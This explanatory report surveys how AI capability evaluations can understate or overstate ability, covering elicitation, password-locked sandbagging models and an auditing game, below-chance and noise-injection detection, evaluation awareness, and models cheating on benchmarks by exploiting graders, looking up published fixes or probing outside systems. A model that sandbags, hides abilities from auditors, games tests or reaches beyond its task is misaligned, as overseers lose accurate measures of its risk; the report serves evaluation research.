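Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* also points out that researchers can check whether elicitation recovers an ability only if they have already seen that ability, as Greenblatt and colleagues had with the password. Nobody can build a test model that hides an ability nobody has yet brought out in any model. Such experiments can show that a method fails, but success on known abilities is only indirect evidence about unknown ones. Redwood is more hopeful about the separate worry that real models underperform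 by a different mechanism from the test models. It thinks tests on a few models with varied causes of underperformance might largely settle that question.

### What people could extract and what inputs could unlock

Redwood distinguishes two kinds of elicitation, both of which aim to put an upper bound on how dangerous a model could be. Human-bounding elicitation looks at how much dangerous performance a human user could get from the model by prompting, scaffolding or training it. Generalization-bounding elicitation looks at how dangerous the model could become if inputs in real use bring out behaviour that the tests didn't.

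Evaluators judge what human users could do with a model by comparing their own team with those users. If 100 skilled contractors work full-time to misuse a model and fail, a lone attacker with less skill and the same access will probably fail too. The comparison is less convincing for openly published models, because no team is as capable as the whole community that works with them. Scaffolds and training methods also improve over time. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can repeat the test and add restrictions when the results get worse, but it can't add them once it has published the weights.

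A tester with a public API account has roughly the same access to the model as a criminal with one. If the tester is at least as skilled and spends as much, the test result is reasonable evidence of what that criminal could do. It is poor evidence of what someone who has stolen the weights could do, because they can fine-tune the model. AISI therefore considers how attackers differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power.

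Comparing skills doesn't show how a model will perform on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose Larch performs badly at hacking in tests but well when it is running in a real company's network. This could happen without any user discovering a clever prompt. To rule it out through fine-tuning, evaluators have to show that Larch also underperforms on the training tasks, and that the training removes the underperformance on the test tasks too.

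Redwood explains how each step can fail. Suppose evaluators have ten dangerous tasks and randomly choose five for training and five for testing. The model does badly at one of the test tasks, colluding with another AI model. The evaluators can't conclude that it would never collude, because it might be underperforming only on collusion. Training on the other five tasks wouldn't correct this, because the model wouldn't be underperforming on them.

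Human demonstrations can also hold a model back. On RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research, AI agents run the scoring program about eight times as often as human experts. A model trained to imitate the humans might therefore perform worse than one that works in its own way. Reinforcement learning lets the model find better strategies, but only if it tries them. A model might be able to avoid trying them deliberately, which would be a form of sandbagging.

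### Does fine-tuning reveal an ability or teach one?

Fine-tuning may create the ability it is meant to measure. A person who fails a Spanish test and passes after a year of lessons didn't know Spanish all along. Likewise, if evaluators train a model on hundreds of worked examples of attacks, its new score may reflect what they taught it.

The objection matters less for the question about human users, because an attacker who can fine-tune a model doesn't care whether the ability was already there, only how hard it is to get. For the question about unfamiliar inputs, the difference is crucial, because the original model wouldn't have shown a skill that the evaluators taught it. Redwood expects that even GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, could learn to behave harmfully whenever the date 2024 appears in its prompt. A high score after that training would show only that the model can learn that behavior.

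Evaluators can reduce this risk by training the model on one kind of task and testing it on another. The training may remove a general habit of underperforming on both kinds, while specific knowledge from the training tasks is less useful on the test. But if the tasks are too different, the training may fail to bring out an ability that the model hides only on the test tasks.

The best reply to the objection is that revealing an ability should take much less data than teaching it. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, by Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), proposes measuring this by how much useful information the model absorbs during training. Comparing scores before and after training isn't enough, because a model with a hidden ability and a model with no ability can start from the same score and improve by the same amount.

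They measure how surprising each correct answer is to the model. If the model gives the correct answer a probability p, its cost in bits is −log₂ p. A blind guess among four options has a probability of 1/4 and costs 2 bits, while complete confidence in the correct answer costs nothing. The excess description length, or EDL, is

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L

Here ℓ₁ is the model's loss on the first training answer before training on it, ℓ₂ is its loss on the second after training on the first, and so on. L is its average loss on answers to new questions after all training, and n is the number of training examples.

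Suppose two models each train on 100 four-option questions. Both start by guessing, at 2 bits per answer, and finish at 0.5 bits, which means a probability of about 71% for the correct answer. At that final rate, 100 answers would take 50 bits, and EDL is the number of bits used beyond that. The first model drops to 0.5 bits after two examples, so it uses 2 × 2 + 98 × 0.5 = 53 bits and its EDL is 3 bits. The second improves steadily and averages 1.25 bits per answer, so it uses 125 bits and its EDL is 75 bits. Although their final scores are the same, training probably drew out an ability the first model already had, while the second had to learn the material.

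*Bits That Count* applied this measure to several model families and to tasks ranging from arithmetic to multi-step reasoning. It found that elicitation needed orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance, and that one example was sometimes enough. Controlled experiments linked the difference to whether the model had relevant knowledge before training.

Other evidence comes from limiting how much of the model can change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. Because so few parameters can't hold much new knowledge, most of the ability was probably already in the model.

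This reply works best for complex abilities. A few examples can't teach a model organic chemistry, so if its chemistry improves sharply after four demonstrations, it almost certainly knew the chemistry already. But a few examples may be enough to teach a simple rule, such as Redwood's date trick, so a small EDL doesn't prove that the model followed that rule before. Donoway and colleagues also warn that a model may improve quickly at first because it is learning the answer format. Evaluators should therefore check that the improvement continues once the format is right.

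### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets commitments for the developers who sign it and covers the general-purpose AI (GPAI) models that pose the greatest risks. It defines model elicitation as technical work that systematically enhances a model's capabilities so that evaluators can accurately measure the full range that "can likely be attained". The same definition applies to a model's tendencies, its effects, and what its tools and access allow it to do.

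According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Appendix 3.2 requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods that minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model during the evaluation. These methods must also match the abilities of people who might misuse the model and the way the developer expects customers to use it. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, lists methods such as changing the compute budget, scaffold, tools and prompts, and fine-tuning the model.

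The Code's definitions make this a demanding standard. "State of the art" means the forefront of research and goes beyond best practice, so a developer can't comply just by matching its competitors. "Deception" includes a model detecting an evaluation and underperforming. "Model" generally covers all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced ones with few or no safeguards, so a score from the public version, with its refusals and filters, is not enough when a more dangerous version exists.

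The Code also requires results to be valid and reproducible. It suggests that developers vary the strength of their prompts, repeat tests under different conditions, inspect records of what the model did and keep test data out of training. Developers can demonstrate reproducibility by giving the EU's AI Office enough detail about their tests, including the elicitation methods. The AI Office could then judge how hard a developer had tried to draw out a dangerous ability before reporting that the model lacked it.

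## Can a model hide its ability from a test?

A model can hide its ability from a test if someone trains it to. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), one team of researchers trained some of five models to underperform. A second team, which had the weights of all five, could not reliably tell which ones were hiding an ability. There is much weaker evidence that current models hide abilities unprompted in ordinary capability tests.

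### Four causes of a low score

Suppose Larch, the invented model, solves 20 of 100 hacking tasks. The 80 failures could have four causes:

- Inability: Larch lacks the skill, and no better setup would help.
- Poor elicitation: Larch could do more with a clearer prompt, a working tool or a larger budget.
- Refusal: Larch declines the task because its developer trained it to.
- Sandbagging: Larch could solve the tasks in this setup but deliberately does worse, on its own account or because someone made it.

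Open refusals are the easiest to find. In its biology tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used automated probes to identify refusals and counted each one as a success to get a cautious upper limit on the score. *GPT-6 Astra the System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* argues that the few large gains in those tests are probably artefacts of this adjustment. If a new model refuses more often than the old one, its upper limit can rise without any gain in ability.

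Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is hard to distinguish from inability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that someone who sees only a model's actions can't tell conclusively whether a poor result was intentional. The model's written reasoning may help, but many API customers can't see it.

A developer can also cause hidden underperformance by accident. Taylor and colleagues give the example of training that discourages refusals. If the training penalises only open refusals, the model may learn to give poor answers instead. Its score would then understate its ability, though "sandbagging" fits this case only loosely because nobody intended the low score.

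### Instructed, trained or unprompted?

Much of the research uses models told or trained to underperform. *Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) cites van der Weij and colleagues, who showed in 2024 that leading models could follow an instruction to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities while keeping their general scores. It also cites Meinke and colleagues, who found strategic underperformance that nobody had explicitly requested. That is closer to a model sandbagging on its own, but the researchers had constructed the scenarios.

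OpenAI reported in 2026 that GPT-6 Astra could sandbag, or deliberately underperform, without detection when testers told it to. This does not show that the model holds back in normal tests.

To look for sandbagging that nobody had prompted, Anthropic had an AI model check a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from Claude Opus 4.6's dangerous-capability tests for sandbagging or refusals. The check depends on Opus 4.6 at least sometimes writing down what it is doing. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's view that a model would be unlikely to sandbag and never mention it. He doubts that evaluators can rely on models mentioning it for much longer.

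Mowshowitz suspects unprompted sandbagging in a later OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra. His November 2026 review of its system card notes that the model scored slightly lower than GPT-6 Astra on some biology tests, while one outside tester, Sequitur Research, found large improvements and another, SecureBio, found some improvements and some declines. His best explanation is that the model recognized that it was being tested and was less inclined to do well.

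He inferred this from the pattern of scores, and nobody measured it directly. The testers used different evaluations, so differences in tasks, prompts or refusals could also explain the disagreement. To support his explanation, someone would have to show that the model can do the tasks it failed, and then rule out refusal and poor elicitation.

### The auditing game

Taylor and colleagues at AISI, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic set up a contest between two teams of three or four people. The red team trained five models and chose the tests. The blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging, and on which tests, without knowing how the red team had trained the models. It could compare them with Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model that it knew to be honest.

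The sandbaggers were password-locked, like the models in the previous section, so the red team could prove that they had the ability they were hiding. Each had to score at least 10 points higher on some test with the password than without it. The red team could also train the honest models to have odd habits that would arouse suspicion, as long as the training didn't lower their scores by more than 5 points.

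The tests covered reasoning, programming, hacking, graduate-level science and noughts and crosses. The blue team gave its verdicts twice, first after 160 person-hours without training the models, and again after another 80 during which it could train them. Each percentage is the team's confidence that the model was sandbagging.

| Model | What it was | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
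| Cedar | Sandbagger on many tests, imitating a weaker model | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking tasks only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest copy of Llama-3.1-8B, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The blue team correctly classified one of the five models in the first phase (Oak) and two in the second (Cedar and Maple). Guessing by coin toss would get two or three right on average. Five models are too few to estimate an error rate. The blue team also probably exaggerated its confidence, because the rules required at least 90% confidence to classify a model as a sandbagger.

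In the first phase, the blue team relied mainly on black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. It read transcripts, partly with AI tools, and looked for implausible mistakes. It also tried worked examples and 16 other system prompts, including irrelevant ones such as Bible verses, because it expected a sandbagger's score to jump under some of them.

Both methods failed on Cedar. The red team had trained it to match the probabilities that Llama-3.1-8B gives to each possible next word, so its mistakes looked like those of a weak model. For example, one question asked for the number of musical instruments in a list that included five trombones. Both models listed the trombones as a single item, and Cedar answered 8 while Llama-3.1-8B answered 6. With the password, Cedar gave the correct answer, 11. Cedar also gained less from the prompts than the honest Yew did. The blue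 team reported that it was "confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

The blue team's expectations misled it about Yew. Yew was a copy of the honest comparison model, so it behaved the same way, but the team had expected a more capable model and found Yew's habit of repeating failed commands suspicious. The team's prompts succeeded only with Oak, whose score on the hacking tasks rose by 8 points.

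The blue team also used deception probes, which are simple classifiers run on a model's internal activity. The team trained its probes on activity recorded while a model played an honest or a dishonest character. The probes correctly gave high readings for Cedar on many tests, but they also reacted to Baobab's double negatives, and the probe for Oak didn't work. The team didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them, although doing so would have led to somewhat better verdicts.

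### Recovery from one demonstration

Training worked best. For each model and test, the blue team trained the model many times on one transcript of a Claude Opus model solving a task correctly, then kept the version with the largest gain. Cedar scored higher after this training than it had with the password, and the blue team correctly changed its verdict.

The blue team ran out of time before it could train Oak on a hacking task. The researchers did this training after the game, and Oak's score rose by about 35 points. The password had raised the score by only 13 points, which means much of the gain from training did not come from recovering the ability that the red team had locked.

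Honest models sometimes improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, which is one reason the blue team kept suspecting it. The honest comparison model gained 10 points on some reasoning tasks. In noughts and crosses, training brought most models close to 100%, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could copy the winning moves. Keeping the best of several trained versions also favors lucky scores, which makes a false accusation more likely.

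Training on one test and measuring another did not solve the problem. Cedar improved on tests it hadn't trained on, but Oak, which sandbagged only on hacking, did not. The blue team took this as a sign that Oak was honest and dropped its correct verdict that Oak was sandbagging. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests recovered no performance in either sandbagger.

Taylor and colleagues conclude that sandbagging may be easier to remove than to detect. Removing it may be enough for someone who only wants an accurate score. Real sandbaggers may be harder to unlock than password-locked models (see the previous section), but they might be easier to catch from their transcripts because they may have to reason about when to underperform, whereas the red team trained that decision directly into its models.

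An API user could repeat the transcript reading and the prompts, but these methods misled the blue team most. Probes require access to the model's internal activity, and training on a demonstration is possible only if the developer offers fine-tuning. Black-box methods did better in an easier trial game, where the honest models had no distracting habits. In that game, the blue team caught one of two sandbaggers, became moderately suspicious of the other and accused none of the three honest models. An API user therefore has some chance of catching crude sandbagging, but little chance against a developer who has trained a model to imitate a weaker one.

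### Scores below chance

Another test that needs only an API is to check whether a model scores well below chance on multiple-choice questions. Someone who doesn't know the answers should do about as well as a guesser. To do much worse, they would normally have to recognise the right answers and avoid them. Neuropsychologists use this reasoning to identify patients who fake an impairment.

On 100 questions with four options each, a guesser gets 25 right on average. The probability of getting 12 or fewer right is

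P(X ≤ 12) = Σ C(100, i) × 0.25^i × 0.75^(100 − i), for i from 0 to 12

As in the pass@k formula, C counts combinations. The total is about 0.10%, so a score of 12 is strong evidence that the model wasn't guessing at random. But a tester who checks 50 model-subject pairs has about a 5% chance of finding at least one such score by luck, so they should set a stricter threshold.

A model can also score 12 without hiding its ability. A model with no knowledge of the subject that always answers B scores 12 if B is correct for only 12 of the questions. Shuffling the options prevents this. A model can also score this low if the wrong options were written to exploit a common misconception that it shares.

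A score above chance doesn't rule out that a model is hiding its ability. Cacioli points out that scores below chance are rare even among people who feign impairment. A model that imitates a weaker one doesn't need to score that low.

Cacioli tried the test on three small models: Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. He gave each 500 questions in physics, law, psychology and economics, with ten options per question, so chance was 10%. He told the models to underperform, as if they were much weaker. None of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored below chance. The lowest score was 15.6%, for Llama in law.

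When told to do badly, Qwen and Phi gave the same answers as before to most questions. Llama followed the instruction, but by favouring certain positions in the list instead of avoiding correct answers. It chose option E 31.8% of the time and option F 26.1%. In physics, its score on questions whose correct answer was E rose by 32.7 points.

Qwen and Phi could avoid correct answers when given a more precise instruction. When told to choose the least likely option, Qwen scored 2.4% in economics and Phi scored 3.0%. So the test failed because telling them to "underperform" didn't lead them to look for the right answer and avoid it.

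The options had been in a fixed order, so Llama might have preferred E and F because of the wrong answers listed there. Cacioli's *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) checked this by rotating every option to a new position. Llama still chose E 49.9% of the time, compared with 51.2% before. After the rotation, it got 72.1% of the questions right when the correct answer was at E and 4.3% when the correct answer was at A.

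These totals are good evidence of a preference for position, but Cacioli's main preregistered test was ambiguous. He had expected Llama to choose the same letter before and after the rotation on more than half the questions, but it did so on only 37.3%. The result also comes from one small model, because Llama was the only one of the three that followed the instruction.

An API user can look for the same pattern by counting how often a model picks each letter. Cacioli used these counts to calculate an entropy, which is 1 if the model picks all ten letters equally often and 0 if it always picks the same one. Llama's entropy fell from 0.972 to 0.681 when it was told to underperform. Nobody yet knows how often an unusual prompt would cause a similar drop in an honest model, and a more capable model might underperform without favouring any letter.

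Larger models may be easier to catch with the original below-chance test. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, from November 2026, gave four models an incentive to answer incorrectly. Llama-3.3-70B scored 16.5% on the four-option benchmark MMLU, well below the 25% expected from guessing. Qwen3-32B scored about 27%, so the below-chance test would have missed it.

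### Noise injection and attention heads

Evaluators who have the weights can try to disrupt sandbagging with noise injection, which means adding small random numbers to the weights and running the test again. If the mechanism behind the underperformance is more fragile than the ability, a little noise may break that mechanism first and raise the score. A model that isn't sandbagging should usually score lower with noise. Tice and colleagues reported this pattern in 2024, and Taylor and colleagues tested noise injection on Cedar and Oak after the auditing game.

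The researchers divided the best score across noise levels by the score without noise. The average ratio was 1.094 on tasks where the models sandbagged and 1.038 on tasks where they performed well. If a model normally scores 40%, those ratios would raise its score to about 43.8% and 41.5%. The difference was statistically significant, but it is too small and inconsistent to show whether a model is sandbagging on a single task. Taking the best of several noisy scores tends to push the ratio above 1 even for an honest model. When the researchers had only told a model to sandbag, noise typically doubled its score.

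The November 2026 study compared noise injection with a more targeted method. An attention head is one of the many small components through which a language model passes information between words. The researchers recorded the output of every head while a model answered the same questions under an instruction to be honest and under the incentive to answer incorrectly. They then proceeded as follows:

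1. They measured how strongly the outputs of each pair of heads varied together, and treated the strongest 25% of pairs as connected.
2. They sorted the heads into groups that were closely connected when the model was honest.
3. They looked for heads that lost the most connections within their group when the model sandbagged.
4. They switched off a small share of these heads at the last token of the prompt.

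Connections within groups were weaker when the models sandbagged, in all 16 combinations of four models and four grouping methods. Switching off the selected heads recovered more of the hidden performance than switching off the same number of random heads, and it lowered scores by at most 1.25 points when the model was not sandbagging.

The method worked well with some prompts. Five worked examples raised Llama-3.3-70B's MMLU score from 16.5% to 20.0%, and switching off the selected heads as well raised it to 47.1%. A version that also trained a few settings for these heads on correct demonstrations reached 76.8%. Noise injection raised the score to 40.7% on average, but results varied widely. It also raised Qwen3-32B's score from 27% to 56%, but slightly lowered that of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B.

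These results come from instructed sandbagging. On two password-locked versions of a Mistral model, the trained version of the head method scored about 52%, compared with about 16% for noise injection. But simply putting five worked examples in the prompt gave scores of 58% on one and 51% on the other, so an API user could have recovered about as much from these two models without access to the weights. Cedar resisted prompting, so how well prompting works depends on how the model was made to sandbag.

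The attention-head study measured how much performance the researchers could recover, but not how often the method would wrongly flag a model that wasn't sandbagging. A higher score after switching off heads doesn't prove sandbagging, since the change may also help a model whose abilities were only poorly elicited.

### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. It matters most for behaviour scores, which measure what a model tends to do, such as whether it lies. A model can behave well when it recognises such a test, but recognising a mathematics problem as a test question doesn't help it find the answer.

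Awareness of being tested could still change a capability score in several ways. The model might sandbag, work more carefully because it expects grading, or decide that a difficult task has no solution and stop early. In one hacking test, OpenAI found that much of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning about the evaluation concerned whether the task was intentionally impossible. Giving up for that reason would lower the score even though the model wasn't trying to hide anything. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states as fact that models behave better when they know someone is testing them, but says only that capable models "may" also moderate their performance on other evaluations.

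The available figures mostly measure how often models mention a test in their reasoning. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found such mentions in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples and 27.7% of GPT-5.5's at the same reasoning effort. Astra's rate rose to 50.6% at maximum effort. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because the model was so often aware of the test and Apollo had only three days with it.

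Models' reasoning shows awareness of evaluation less often when the work looks real. OpenAI used simulated tools to replay 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of evaluation in 9.6% of these runs and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models.

Counts of this kind miss awareness that a model doesn't write down, and different measures can disagree. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.8* reports that Anthropic found more written awareness in that model than in its recent predecessors, while Petri, an automated auditing tool, gave the opposite result. Anthropic believed the Petri result was wrong.

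These rates can't be converted into points on a capability test. OpenAI checked whether awareness of being tested explained one behaviour result. Astra had 53% fewer serious misbehaviour flags than Sol across the replayed tasks, and about 57% fewer when OpenAI left out every task on which either model had mentioned a test. The awareness that the models expressed in writing therefore doesn't explain Astra's lower rate. A tester could compare capability scores in the same way, but models may mention tests more often on strange or difficult tasks, so a difference in scores could come from the tasks.

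A better experiment would give the model two versions of each task, one with the usual signs of a test and one presented as ordinary work. Suppose Larch solves 50% of the obvious tests and 60% of the disguised ones. With 100 tasks in each version, treated as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. With 400 in each, it is about 3.5 points, and chance is an unlikely explanation. An API user could run this experiment. However, the disguise must not make the tasks easier, and a model that recognises both versions as tests may show no gap.

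## When does a score overstate what the model can do?

A score is too high when the model passes tasks without having the ability they test, because it cheated, the answers had leaked, or the grader accepted wrong work. When testers cut off one model's access to published solutions, its score on a set of software repairs fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

### Three estimates for one model

METR defines cheating as raising a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In June 2026, METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with its ReAct scaffold. On one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to get information about the tests that would grade it. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

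METR's estimates of the model's 50% time horizon, none of which it considered robust, differ in how they count these runs:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

To see why the estimates differ so much, suppose Larch, the invented model, attempts ten long tasks. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% (3 out of 10) if the cheats count as failures, 50% (3 out of 6) if the tester leaves them out, and 70% (7 out of 10) if they count as successes.

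Converting these rates to time horizons widens the gap. If each task takes a person 16 hours and Larch's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon (a typical ratio), the three success rates give 50% horizons of about 6, 16 and 43 hours on METR's logistic curve.

METR's real estimates of the horizon, 270 hours and 71 hours, are even further apart. The 270-hour estimate is mostly extrapolation because it is far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. The interval around the 71-hour estimate is so wide because leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several informative long tasks.

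Counting cheats as failures assumes that the model would otherwise have failed all those tasks, and counting them as successes assumes that it would have solved them all. Leaving them out can distort the score, as leaving out refusals can, because cheating may be more common on hard tasks. METR found that agents routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions on such tasks. If Larch cheats mainly on tasks it finds hard, its honest success rate is probably below 50%.

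METR's usual rule prevents unearned credit, but it can also understate a capable model's ability. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, and below Claude Mythos.

### Can cheating count as ability?

A model that extracts hidden source code has shown some skill at getting around software protections. Whether this should raise its score depends on what the score is for. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, describes a test in which models had to use a known software flaw to make a server stop responding. GPT-4o instead overwhelmed the server with endless random data. That might satisfy an attacker who only wanted the server offline, but it isn't evidence that GPT-4o can exploit the flaw.

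AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a more serious case. A setup error by AISI had made a hacking task impossible to solve. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own test systems, which triggered a security alert but did no damage. The run is useful evidence about the model's persistence and its willingness to go outside the task, but counting it as a solution would have been wrong even if the attempt had succeeded.

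Evaluators can correct a score without knowing what the model intended, because an illegitimate success raises the score by the same amount whether or not it was deliberate. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) calls an apparent success that isn't legitimate an "unearned pass" and reserves "violation" for cases with evidence of deliberate exploitation.

The rate of cheating also depends on the tester's choices. METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect it. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports that attempts to cheat increased when a model was told to keep working without stopping. Testers may use such instructions to prevent a model from giving up early, so trying to elicit better performance can raise the score partly by encouraging cheating.

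Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, sensibly recommend including explicit rules in the prompt, but AISI observed cases in which a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. Every model in AISI's analysis of hacking tests attempted to cheat in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. More capable models did not consistently cheat more often, and AISI thinks the details of a model's training have a large effect.

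### Answers found during the test

A model can find the answer online or in files testers left within its reach. This is also cheating if the rules forbid it. CAISI distinguishes looking up an answer from exposure to it in training, because a model can look up the answer even to a task published after the model's release.

Tests built from old software bugs are especially likely to overstate what a model can do. The developers' own fixes for the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and its intended successor, SWE-Bench Pro, are already public, so a model may be able to look them up. It couldn't do that in ordinary work, where nobody has written the fix yet.

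Successful lookups were rare in CAISI's older logs, which included models such as o3 and GPT-5. Hamin and Edelman report them in at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and 0.1% on SWE-bench Verified. Jain, who works for the coding company Cursor, found far more with Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum effort setting.

An AI auditor read 731 of the model's runs on SWE-Bench Pro without knowing which had passed. It concluded that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the published solution. In 57% of all runs the model found the solution on the web, and in 9% it found it in the program's version history, which the testers had supplied with the task. Cursor then removed the history and blocked internet access except for approved software packages. The scores changed as follows:

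| Model | Open setup | Restricted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (maximum effort) | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor's own model) | 74.7% | 54.0% |

The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point, and OpenAI's models generally lost less than Opus 4.8. Cursor has a commercial interest in these comparisons and promotes its own private benchmark, but its own model had the largest drop. Some of the problem was specific to the task files Cursor used. SWE-bench's maintainers had already removed the later history from newer versions, though this would not have prevented the web searches.

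Opus 4.8 could probably have solved most of the tasks whose solutions it copied, since it still scored 73% in the restricted setup, compared with 87.1% before. If Cursor had instead counted every copied solution as a failure, the score would have dropped to about 32% (37% of 87.1%), which is much further from the truth than the uncorrected score.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern. A leading model had copied published solutions word for word on 351 tasks it passed. When it could not reach GitHub, the site that hosts the code, it still passed 237 of those tasks, or about two-thirds. GPT-5.6 Sol's 11.3 hours may likewise be too low because it could have solved some tasks without cheating, although that was probably less likely on METR's longest tasks.

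A smaller model can gain as much from looking up answers. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) reports that an agent using Qwen3.8-27B cheated in 19 of 60 trials on SWE-Bench Pro, which raised its score from 50% to 65%. The sample is small, so the 15-point gain amounts to only nine trials.

Models don't get every high score by looking up answers. On Dan and colleagues' revised benchmark, Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in only 5% of its runs when the network was open, and it still solved 99.4% of the tasks when those sites were blocked.

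### Answers remembered from training

Even a model with no internet access may have seen the solution in training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company checked GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for this. It used GPT-5 to question each model about each task over as many as 15 turns, adapting the questions to the replies. Each model reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so in one case when given only the task's ID.

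This proves exposure but doesn't show how many points it added. One clue is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. In one, the tests required a setting called edit_only, which the description never clearly asked for. In its reasoning, the model mentioned that a later version of the software had introduced the setting. If memory explains all 31 successes, it added about 6 points to the model's score on the 500 tasks. But some of the 31 may have been good guesses, and memory may also have helped with easier tasks.

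Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, measured exposure differently. They gave models each task's identification code and a few fragments of its description, and human experts checked whether the replies contained details that weren't in the prompt. For every model, more than 65% of SWE-bench Verified tasks produced evidence of such recall, and for more than 18% the model recalled specific parts of the repair or the tests. The second figure is stronger evidence of exposure to the answers, because someone who knows a program well can often guess which file contains a fault.

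Chen and colleagues then disguised the programs, without changing how they worked, to test how much the models relied on familiar material. They reworded the task descriptions, renamed files and functions, changed the order of the code and rewrote parts of it. Scores fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points across the tested models, which included GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4-mini. Renaming had the largest effect of any single change.

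Success rates may have dropped on disguised code just because it is harder to work with. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on tasks created after the models' release. On these tasks, success rates held steady when the code was disguised, although the models needed more work to reach the answers. This is evidence that the earlier drop came from losing familiar cues. Continually updated benchmarks are limited in scale, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, so these tasks may not reveal a small drop.

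Some of this familiarity is relevant to ability. A developer who works on Django, a popular web framework, benefits from a model that already knows its files and functions. A company with private code doesn't get this benefit, so the original score overstates what the model can do for that company.

### Faulty grading

SWE-bench grades each solution with the software tests included in the original developers' change. If a test checks too little, it accepts incomplete work, which raises the score. A test can also lower the score by rejecting correct work if it requires something the task never mentioned.

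In February 2026, OpenAI reported an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts each. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required particular details of the solution, and in 18.8% they checked for features missing from the description. For example, one set of tests required a function named get_annotation, although the task description never mentioned that name.

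These percentages apply only to tasks that were hard for o3. Across the whole benchmark, about 82 of 500 tasks, or 16%, are flawed. A model that failed all of these and solved the rest would score about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room to measure genuine progress.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew that advice after auditing the newer benchmark in July. In the audit, described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter first flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of these broken, while a separate group of engineers identified 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of tasks were broken overall. An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimated that 15–24% were unsolvable. A task can be broken but still solvable, since weak tests make it easier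 to pass.

When OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro, the leading score was 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks were broken, sound tasks could contribute at most 70 points, so at least 10 points must have come from broken ones. A model might have passed a broken task by guessing an unstated requirement, remembering or looking up the original solution, or submitting incomplete work that the tests accepted. The engineers judged weak tests to be the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the AI agents put the figure at 4.1%.

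Most of the faults that Dan and colleagues found in SWE-Bench Pro would lower scores. Of the 480 tasks they repaired or removed, 403 had faults that could make correct work fail, such as unstated requirements or broken grading software. Only 56 had faults that made passing too easy, because the instructions revealed part of the solution or the tests were too weak. However, one of their two audits looked for faults only in failed runs, so it could not find work that the tests had wrongly accepted.

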